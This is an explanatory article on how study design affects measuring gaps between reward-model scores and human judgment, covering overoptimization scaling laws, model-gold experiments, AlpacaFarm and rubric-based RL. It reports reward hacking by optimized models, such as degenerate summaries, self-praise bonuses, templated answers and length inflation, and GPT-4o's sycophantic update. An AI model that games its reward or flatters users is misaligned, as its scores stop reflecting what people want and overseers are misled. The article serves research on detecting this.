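# Human quality labels for testing reward models: how study design decides whether proxy-gold gaps can be measured

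## What does it mean to compare a reward model with human judgment?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates, as a numerical score, how highly people would rate another model's output, usually a language model's reply to a prompt. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of methods for training language models on people's preferences. People can't judge every output of a training run, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores to guide the rest of the training. The score is a proxy for human judgment, and it can rise faster than the quality people would find in the outputs, or keep rising while that quality falls.

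Measuring the difference requires an estimate of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model. The gold reward is the quality that the proxy is supposed to track, and it has no definite value until someone states whose judgment counts and what question those people answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to a reader who sees only the summary, and they used their own judgment as the standard. On a subset of comparisons, the labelers they hired agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. A single human judgment, or gold label, is therefore an error-prone estimate of the gold reward, even when it comes from the people who defined it.

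### From pairwise choices to a score

Raters see a prompt with two outputs and pick the better one. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons of summaries. To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that a judge prefers one item to another. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

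If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73 percent probability, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. The reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that produces one number, the score. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen output.

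Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Researchers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a larger reward model in place of human raters, set zero at the language model's average score before optimization.

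### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL distance

Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a reward model. The language model generates n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores of the model's outputs as reward and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the original. The penalty makes the model less likely to collapse onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

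That movement has a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance. Take an output from the optimized system, divide its probability under that system by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over many outputs. A distance of zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n the usual expression, with natural logarithms, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

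which comes to 0.19 for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. It grows slowly. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000 and reached a distance of only about 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true distance for this model cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true distance when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an output, which is a fair assumption for long replies but a poor one for yes-or-no answers.

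KL distance is also of little use for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with human raters. At a given average reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, but the reinforcement-learning model had moved further from its starting point. A curve of quality against KL distance can therefore be interpreted within one method, but is hard to compare with a curve from another.

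### Shortfall, turnover and ranking error

Researchers use "gap" for at least three different quantities, and a study designed to measure one may be unable to detect the others.

A shortfall means that gold reward rises by less than proxy reward. The proxy-gold gap measures this as the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in gold reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the signed gap as the average proxy reward minus the average true reward, and requires both to be on a declared common scale because the result changes with the proxy's units and its zero. Comparing gains subtracts the gap that existed before optimization, so the choice of zero no longer matters. If a proxy overrates every output by the same amount, it picks the same outputs as a perfect one would, and the proxy-gold gap is correctly zero. Both rewards must still be in the same units,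 and achieving this depends partly on what raters are asked to do.

A turnover is the point after which further optimization lowers the gold reward while the proxy score still rises. Finding one requires knowing only whether the gold reward rises or falls with further optimization, so the proxy can be in any units. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a legal reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The fall in accuracy is informative even though nobody can say how many correct answers a proxy gain of 0.262 corresponds to.

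Stiennon and colleagues ran the experiment with human judges. They trained models against an early version of their reward model, using progressively weaker penalties, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the summaries got worse, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Because the predictions and the labelers' choices both concerned preference over the same references, the experiment could show both a shortfall against the prediction and a turnover in human preference.

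Gold reward can follow courses other than that rise and fall. Wahi, drawing on earlier work on selection at inference time, lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Gold reward can also stay flat. In a production case that Wahi reports, a prompt change raised a model judge's pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The gold measure failed to rise with the proxy but did not fall, and this lack of gain does not depend on the scale used.

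Ranking error on a fixed test set is the share of output pairs that the reward model orders differently from human judges. It is popular because it is easy to obtain and can be measured before any optimization, but it describes only the outputs in the test set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized model's outputs. A fixed test set can measure how well the reward model predicts preferences on the training distribution while entirely missing how well it does on the optimized model's outputs.

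Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well ranking accuracy predicts the results of optimization. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold model, standing in for human judgment, while the other nine served as proxies to optimize against. Accuracy had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, so it was informative, but proxies of similar accuracy still led to quite different results. With one gold model, the gold score hardly dropped as best-of-n went further, while with another it dropped for nearly every proxy. All ten models came from the same base model and differed only in their labels, so results for proxies with more varied origins could well be harder to predict. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in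 *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, raise a similar objection to using the average correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, because it does not show how quality changes as optimization gets stronger.

Over-optimization is different from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimized model gets higher scores from the reward model even on fresh prompts, but those scores no longer track what people want. Scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model therefore won't expose the problem.

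### The simplest case: gold plus independent noise

Suppose that each output's proxy score equals its gold reward plus an error unrelated to the gold reward. Picking outputs with high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues give the result. If gold reward and error both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of an output, measured from the average, is its proxy score, also measured from the average, times

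gold variance / (gold variance + error variance).

With a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5 the factor is two thirds. Outputs that score 3 above average on the proxy have an expected gold reward of 2 above average. The missing 1 is the shortfall, and it grows in proportion to the score. There is no turnover, because two thirds of a larger number is always larger. Under the same assumptions one can work out the average gains from best-of-n:

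| n | Gain the proxy reports | Gain in gold reward | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 2.87 | 1.91 | 0.96 |

Wen and colleagues' expressions for this case put the same proxy's ranking accuracy at about 80 percent, even though a third of every reported gain is illusory.

The result depends heavily on normality, although Gao and colleagues show that it also holds approximately when the gold reward is normal and the error, whatever its shape, stays within narrow bounds. Correlation between gold reward and error does not make gold reward rise and then fall if the two remain jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies this case and finds that optimizing the proxy still improves the gold reward whenever the gold variance is larger than the error variance. If the error variance is larger and the correlation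 is negative enough, gold reward can fall as the proxy rises, but it falls from the first step because the expected gold reward is linear in the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues observed gold scores that rose and then fell, and concluded that this model cannot fully explain the result. They mainly suspect that the relation between proxy and quality stops holding away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and strong optimization will produce answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. A study therefore cannot confirm a shortfall at mild optimization and extrapolate it to strong optimization.

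### When a gap counts as measurable

A proxy-gold gap is measurable when the random error and bias in its estimate are both smaller than the gap researchers want to detect. Random error is how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new prompts, outputs and judgments. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates from infinitely many repetitions.

The legal reasoning figures show the effect of random error. Accuracy at steps 15, 30 and 45 was 0.500, 0.440 and 0.333, or 42, 37 and 28 correct answers out of 84. If the checkpoints are treated as separate samples, the standard error of a difference between two of them is nearly 8 points. The 6-point drop by step 30 is smaller than one standard error, and the full drop of about 17 points is a little over two. The sample is therefore evidence that accuracy declined between steps 15 and 45, but it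 is too small to show when the decline began. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the change over the complete run. *Better Call Reward* reports that, of 320 held-out examples, the model got 141 right before training and wrong after it, and only 4 wrong before and right after.

Rater bias can hide a gap of any size. In the table's row for n = 16, the true gap is 0.72. If the proxy's error comes from overvaluing some surface feature, and the raters overvalue it half as much, their labels will show a gold gain of 1.80 instead of 1.44, and the study will measure a gap of only 0.36. Ten times as many labels from the same raters would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval. Length is an obvious candidate for such a feature. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for the greater length of their models' summaries, the rate at which people preferred those summaries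 to the references dropped by about 5 points.

A bias that grows as optimization proceeds is more harmful than one that stays constant, because a constant bias cancels when one subtracts the starting point. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o came close to the harmful case. The company withdrew it after three days because the model flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they said. According to Lambert, offline benchmarks looked good and A/B testers preferred the new version, but expert testers reported that it "felt off". The A/B results were also human judgments, and they did not settle whether the model had become better.

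Random error depends on the number of prompts, the number of judgments, how many judgments each item gets, and whether every level of optimization is tested on the same prompts and against the same reference response, so that differences in difficulty cancel. Bias depends on which outputs people label, whether the labels are independent of the data and raters behind the proxy, what question raters answer, and how their disagreements are combined into one number. If a model supplies some of the labels, its errors can also add bias. Rater mistakes contribute to both kinds of error. They add scatter, and if raters flip some of their judgments at random, every preference rate moves toward 50 percent and real differences in quality look smaller than they are.

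## Why do most studies let another model stand in for people?

To see gold reward rise and then fall, researchers have to estimate it at every level of optimization for every proxy they test. Each estimate needs enough human judgments to keep random error below the differences being measured, which are often small. Gao and colleagues say this expense is why researchers had frequently observed over-optimization but had not carefully measured it. They needed many points to fit curves, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Many later studies have also used a reward model in this role, called a model gold.

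### The 2022 experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. Gao and colleagues labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it, always marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

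These labels contain no rater error. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing each label at random, so that a slightly better output would sometimes lose, but this gave noisier results. (AlpacaFarm, a later test bed with simulated raters, deliberately adds some of that noise back.) Because the higher-scoring output always wins, the labels don't show how much better it was, and the proxies' scores come out on the wrong scale. The researchers corrected this afterwards by rescaling each proxy to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set, which put proxy and gold on the common scale needed to measure the gap between them. A gold model provides those probabilities directly, whereas with people one would have to collect repeated judgments of the same pairs.

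### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL distance between the optimized system and its starting point, and let R(d) be the average gold score at that distance, with R(0) set to 0. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α and β are fitted to the data separately for each optimization method and proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α is the rate at which the gold score first improves, and β determines how quickly that improvement gives way to decline. The second formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

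The best-of-n gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level of zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and four times its KL distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a KL distance of 6.25, or about n = 1,400, but the gold score doesn't return to zero until n is around 200 billion. At any practical n, best-of-n could therefore pass the peak but wouldn't lose all its gains. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance.

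Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, and the gold scores followed the prediction. This result is better evidence than a close fit to existing points, because the formula could easily have failed the test. However, taking sixty times as many samples only raised the KL distance from about 6 to about 10, and its square root, d, from 2.4 to 3.2.

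The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rise roughly in proportion to d but curve too much for a straight line to extrapolate them accurately. Their law therefore predicts the gold score and the point where it starts to fall, but not the proxy-gold gap, which also depends on the proxy score.

The gold model let the researchers change one factor at a time. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization against the same proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. A penalty on KL distance raised the proxy score at a given distance but left the gold score unchanged. Each comparison required at least one new curve, and with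 human labelers each curve would have required a new study.

### The human part of the gap

Gao and colleagues name the main limitation themselves. Over-optimization has a second source, a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and their setup leaves it out. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The limitation is easiest to see if one splits the gap in two. Write P for the gain in proxy score, M for the gain in the model gold's score and H for the gain in quality as people would judge it, all on one scale. Then

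P − H = (P − M) + (M − H).

An experiment that uses a gold model measures the difference between the proxy's scores and the gold model's, but not the difference between the gold model's scores and human judgments. People would find a larger proxy-gold gap than the one measured if the gold model overrates the optimized outputs, and a smaller one if it underrates them. Any error the proxy and gold model share cancels out of the first difference and remains entirely in the second.

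A riddle from the paper's appendix illustrates the second bracket. The prompt is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes letting in water and damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold score rose with the additional optimization, but hardly any human rater would agree that the answer improved. The error in this case is in the gold model, though one riddle can't show how common such errors are, and Gao and colleagues warn that scores for single questions are much more erratic than the averages.

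The omission does limited harm in the 2022 experiment, because the proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so the gold score was their true target by construction. The simulation shows how a learned proxy diverges from whatever produced its labels. The researchers leave open whether the same numbers hold when people produce the labels. One reason they give for doubt is that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other.

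Later studies adopted the method with gold models further removed from people. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, cite the difficulty of obtaining human labels and use Starling-RM-34B, an openly available reward model trained on judgments by AI systems. One of their proxies rewarded only length, at one point per hundred words. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily while the proxy score kept rising. This decline is believable without human raters because the length reward also produced obvious repetition. Their broader conclusion is that long, relevant answers to open-ended questions and consistent answers to closed ones are the key to a high gold reward. On the same evidence, this is harder to accept as a finding about what people value.

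### A gold model trained on votes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that read two outputs and write a verdict on which is better. Their gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one. The judge picked that story in 79 percent of 1,000 held-out pairs.

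The researchers had this gold judge relabel other pairs of Reddit stories, then trained smaller judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) on those labels. Half of the smaller judges, called Answer-Only, give a verdict immediately, while the other half, called Thinking, write out their reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the preferences used to train a story-writing model with online direct preference optimization. This method repeatedly samples two outputs from the current model and makes the preferred one more likely.

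At every size, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold labels on a fixed set of stories more often than the Answer-Only judges did, but they usually trained worse story-writing models. In seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge rated the best model trained by an Answer-Only judge above the best one trained by a Thinking judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which means winning about two comparisons in three. In five of the eight settings, the 95 percent interval for the lead was entirely above zero.

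The gold judge is itself an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, so its preferences may simply resemble those of the winning side. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and report a follow-up with a second judge, a larger Qwen3 model with different instructions. It compared the best outputs of the two sides on 40 prompts in each of two settings. Answer-Only won 42 of the 80 comparisons, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. It is more informative when set beside the win rates that the gold judge's Elo leads imply:

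| Size of the training judge | Answer-Only lead under the gold judge | Win rate this implies | Win rate under the second judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 135 Elo | 69% | 42.5% (28.5–57.8%) |
| 14 billion | 269 Elo | 82% | 62.5% (47.0–75.8%) |

In both settings, the implied rate is above the second judge's interval. The Elo leads are also uncertain, and at the low end of their intervals the implied rates drop to 57 and 68 percent, which are consistent with the second judge's results. The gold judge also picked the checkpoints for the comparison, which tends to inflate its leads. Even so, the size of the Answer-Only advantage seems to depend heavily on which model does the judging, and the follow-up cannot show which judge is closer to human readers.

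The 79 percent agreement also doesn't settle whether the model can stand in for people, because it concerns stories that people wrote, while the Elo ratings concern stories from models under optimization. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter models on both sides, 94 percent of the Answer-Only stories at the peak opened with the same line. The gold judge can't detect this repetition because it compares two stories at a time, and a human rater who saw one pair at a time couldn't either. Replacing the model with people would therefore reveal the problem only if the study also changed what it showed them.

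### Can a biased judge bend the curve?

Other researchers use a stronger model as the gold standard to grade answers that a weaker model, the proxy, has rewarded. The proxy has not learned from the gold model's labels, and the gold score is an estimate of quality that can be wrong. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same answers to prompts outside the training set.

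On a set of 1,000 hard medical prompts with physician-written rubrics, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. By step 600, the gold score on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues argue that judge bias is unlikely to explain why one curve falls while another rises, because a constant bias cancels from every change over time. That reasoning holds only for a constant bias. If the judge's error depends on the kind of output, and training changes the outputs, the gold curve can bend even though quality stays the same. The researchers concede this, so they also examined the outputs. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. At step 600 on the medical prompts, 41.5 percent of all graded criteria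 passed the training judge but failed the gold judge, while 2.5 percent did the reverse.

A large fall in the gold judge's scores is harder to attribute to a difference between the judge and human graders than a small one. For that to explain the science result, the judge's scores would have to have fallen more than 20 points relative to a human grader's over some 400 steps, without any loss of quality, which is hard to believe when the answers are made of templates. The medical decline is only about 3 points, and it could occur if the gold judge penalized repetitive formatting slightly more than a physician would.

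The same doubt applies to the paper's proposed remedy, which is to leave out a random share of the criteria at each training step. Dropping about half of them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score late in training by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 on science. A bias that affects both runs equally cancels out when their scores are compared, but the method also made the outputs more varied. If the gold judge favours variety more than people do, part of the gain comes from that bias.

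Cheap grading also does not reduce the variation between training runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine, the paper reports a gold score of 26.2 with half the criteria dropped, against 23.2 without dropout. The researchers ran the method twice only in this setting, and the other run scored 23.1. Grading a thousand prompts per checkpoint makes each run's score precise, but with the two runs 3.1 points apart, the method's benefit in this setting remains unknown.

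### Checking the reference judge by hand

One way to depend less on the gold model is to build a known error into the proxy. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary judge's score as the reference for quality. The training reward was that score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as praise of the answer within the answer. Subtracting the reference from the reward cancels the first judge's score, so the gap is exactly 0.5 times the share of outputs that earned the bonus, and the first judge's mistakes cannot affect it.

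The claim that quality stalled or declined still rests on the reference judge, though Wang and colleagues have some other evidence. On IFBench, which tests instruction following with verifiable requirements, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. Five of the researchers also rated 120 responses, without knowing how late in training each one came, for whether the rewarded feature was absent, emerging or dominant. Their agreement was high, at 0.897 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These ratings confirm that people can see the shortcut, but they cannot show that the reference judge measures quality correctly, because the raters did not score how good the responses were.

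A more direct check has people score outputs from a number of checkpoints and compares their averages with the judge's. The result is easy to misread if researchers report it as a mean absolute error, the average size of the difference regardless of its direction. Take 24 checkpoints, scores from 0 to 1, and a mean absolute error of about 0.1, which sounds reassuring. Very different patterns give that number:

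| Judge's score minus human score | Mean absolute error | What a flat judge curve would conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | No trend, only noise |
| Grows steadily from 0 to +0.2 | 0.1 | A fall of 0.2 in human-judged quality |
| Grows steadily from −0.2 to +0.2 | about 0.1 | A fall of 0.4 |

In the last row, even the average signed error is zero. For the proxy-gold gap, what matters is how the error changes during optimization (the bracket M − H from before), and averaging over checkpoints removes that information.

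Researchers could answer the question with the same human scores by keeping the sign of each error and fitting a line to the errors over training. If each checkpoint's human average has a standard error of 0.05 and the judge adds no further noise, a line through 24 evenly spaced checkpoints estimates the total drift with a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a drift of 0.1. A study that compares two training methods needs a separate line for each, because the judge's error may grow under only one of them.

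### Where a model gold is enough

There are strong practical reasons to use a model as the gold standard. In *Rubric Dropout*, one medical run of 600 steps involved about 30 rounds of grading on 1,000 prompts with some 12 criteria each, or roughly 360,000 verdicts. The comparison of dropout rates took several such runs, which no team of physicians could have graded. A model can also apply the same instructions to every run, and researchers can have it regrade saved outputs when they change the analysis. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they cut their science results down to the 368 test prompts that didn't occur in the training data. Frequent grading matters because a study that grades only the final checkpoint can miss a turnover.

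A gold model is enough for some general questions about learned proxies, because its scores are the truth by definition. These include whether a larger proxy follows its source of labels further than a smaller one, and whether a formula fitted at mild optimization extends to strong optimization. A gold model can also rule out a training method that fails to improve even the score from the model that supplied its labels. It cannot show whether people would prefer the optimized outputs, how large the gap would be if people judged them, or when further optimization would start to make the outputs worse for people.

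Human labels are most useful where such a claim depends on the gold model's curve. In the medical run above, the claim of a decline depends on the answers from step 240 being better than those from step 600. Physicians could compare the two on the same prompts without grading the 17 rounds in between. Researchers can also use these comparisons to correct the model's scores elsewhere on the curve, if the sample includes outputs from the strongly optimized end, where the judge's errors are least known.

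## Which outputs should people label?

Suppose a language model writes 16 replies to a prompt, and a reward model ranks 15 of them as people would but puts the worst reply at the top. The reward model orders 105 of the 120 pairs of replies correctly, an accuracy of 87.5 percent. Yet best-of-16 would return the worst reply every time, and best-of-8 would return it half the time. If people labeled one random reply to each prompt, only one label in 16 would be for the reply that best-of-16 returns.

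If people label only ordinary outputs, a reward model can look accurate even though it makes errors that matter under optimization. The most direct evidence of how much this happens in practice comes from experiments in which people judged outputs from several levels of optimization.

### Summaries at increasing KL distance

In the over-optimization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers compared increasingly optimized summaries with human-written references. The summaries were optimized against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Only 19 percent of those comparisons included a summary that an earlier reward model had helped to select or produce. Under 6 percent included one from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and that model's KL distance from its starting point was just 1.8.

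The new models moved much further from the starting model. With penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, they reached KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, and an extreme model whose summaries the researchers published reached 250. KL distance is on a logarithmic scale, so a distance of 3.8 means that a typical summary is about 45 times as likely under the optimized model as under the starting model. At 9.4 the ratio is about 12,000, and at 19.0 it is about 180 million. These ratios apply to exact texts, and the starting model may write similar summaries more often. Even so, a large sample of the starting model's outputs could easily contain nothing like the summaries from the most heavily optimized models.

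As optimization increased, human preference rose, then fell below the reward model's predictions, and finally moved in the opposite direction from its scores. At a KL distance of 250, one summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The other published samples repeat much of the same odd vocabulary, and many end by begging for help. They still convey the rough gist of each post, but raters would not need careful instructions to prefer the reference.

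A fixed test can sometimes catch such a weakness in advance. Stiennon and colleagues took reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original only 34 percent of the time. The pleas for help in the over-optimized summaries look like an exaggerated form of the same error, though those summaries were optimized against an earlier version of the reward model. But someone had to think of the feature before building this test. In optimized outputs, raters see the features the reward model overvalues, including ones nobody has thought of.

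The researchers later moved much of their labeling to these outputs. According to the paper's data breakdown, they added about 17,600 comparisons to train the final reward models, and roughly 12,000 of those included a summary from a model optimized against the earlier reward model. They say they had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample from. Most of the 12,000 comparisons were between two summaries from the same model. These pairs can help train a reward model to rank optimized summaries, but they can't show whether the summaries have become worse overall. To measure the proxy-gold gap, raters must compare the optimized outputs with something other than each other, such as a fixed reference response.

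### Why accuracy falls among high-scoring outputs

Reward models also agree less with people when both outputs come from an optimized model. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7 percent of pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, which had learned only from human-written examples. It agreed with them on 62.3 percent of pairs from the model trained with human feedback. Optimization may have exploited the reward model's errors and made its judgments less reliable, but the lower agreement alone doesn't prove this.

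Other measures fell by about as much. ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, agreed with labelers 56.9 percent of the time before the fall and 49.9 percent after, although nobody had optimized these summaries for ROUGE. Labelers also agreed less with each other, by about 10 points, though with a wide margin of error. The simplest explanation is that the optimized summaries were closer in quality and so harder to rank. A fall in accuracy among high-scoring outputs is evidence of a worse reward model only if it is larger than the fall in labelers' agreement with each other on the same pairs.

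Low accuracy also matters little when the outputs are nearly equal in quality, because choosing the worse one barely lowers the gold reward. That loss depends on how much worse the chosen outputs are, which a count of correctly ordered pairs doesn't measure.

### The human and simulated curves in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could replace human raters in experiments of this kind, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that followed simple instructions, collected preferences on 10,000 pairs of its outputs, and trained a reward model on those preferences. They optimized against the reward model using best-of-n, reinforcement learning, and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on outputs chosen by best-of-n. They scored each method by its win rate, the percentage of 805 instructions on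 which the judge preferred its output to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

The researchers ran this procedure with three sources of preferences. The judge changed along with the training labels:

| Labels used to train the reward model | Judge of the optimized outputs | Win rate as optimization increased |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Rose, then fell |
| 13 simulated raters, with 25% of labels flipped | The same simulated raters, without the flips | Rose, then fell |
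| One GPT-4 prompt, almost always consistent | The same GPT-4 prompt | Showed no fall |

In the first row, people both supplied the training labels and judged the results. The findings confirm for general instructions what Stiennon and colleagues had found for summaries. The decline also came early, as the best n was around 16 and reinforcement learning did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps.

The size of the human decline under best-of-n is less certain. Dubois and colleagues give a human win rate of 50.7 percent for best-of-1024 in one table and 51 percent for best-of-16 in another. Either the two win rates are practically equal, which is hard to reconcile with a clear fall between them, or one of the settings is mislabeled. Each win rate also has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so 805 judgments per setting could not reliably detect a fall of 2 or 3 points.

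The GPT-4 row shows only that outputs optimized for GPT-4's preferences did not decline when GPT-4 judged them, not that consistent labels prevent over-optimization. People judged one model trained by reinforcement learning on the GPT-4 labels, stopped at step 30, and gave it a win rate of 50 percent, compared with 44 percent for the starting model. They judged no other point on that curve, so this result confirms a gain at one early point but leaves open whether people would have seen a decline later.

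Human judges also disagreed with the simulated ones about the second row. According to the simulated judges, reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 percent. People gave the best model trained on the simulated preferences 43 percent, slightly less than the starting model's 44. If both groups judged the same model, as they appear to have, the simulated judges found a gain of 10 points where people found none. The simulation reproduced the shape of the human curve, but its win rates were badly wrong.

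### What the 25 percent of flipped labels did

Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels contributed to over-optimization. The crowdworkers scored 0.35 on a measure of how often one judgment differs from the majority of three, while the single GPT-4 prompt scored 0.1. The 13 simulated raters scored 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with them.

The researchers then varied the raters and the label flips separately, using best-of-n. Without flips, win rates kept rising as n increased, both with GPT-4 alone and with the pool of 13 raters. Adding flips accounted for most of the decline. The researchers tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent, and chose 25 because it was the lowest at which the win rate started to fall as n increased. All of these win rates came from simulated raters' judgments. The 25 percent figure was therefore chosen to make the simulation behave like the human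 experiment, not to estimate how often people make mistakes.

Random flips don't change which output raters prefer on average, but they make the same 10,000 pairs less informative, so the reward model has more errors for optimization to exploit. Gao and colleagues found a turnover even with error-free labels, so flips aren't necessary for one. With cleaner labels, the turnover in the AlpacaFarm simulation may have come after n = 1024, the largest value tested.

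The optimized outputs were also visibly different from those people had labeled for training. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with about 565 for answers chosen by best-of-16 with the human-trained reward model and 683 after 40 steps of reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the longer of two outputs 62 percent of the time, so a reward model trained on their labels would likely favor length. But relatively few of its training pairs would have shown whether people still preferred the longer answer when it was more than twice the usual length.

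### Can a fixed test set predict the result?

Running an optimization and having people judge its results is expensive. Several groups have therefore tested whether a reward model's score on an existing set of labeled pairs, which costs almost nothing to compute, predicts those judgments.

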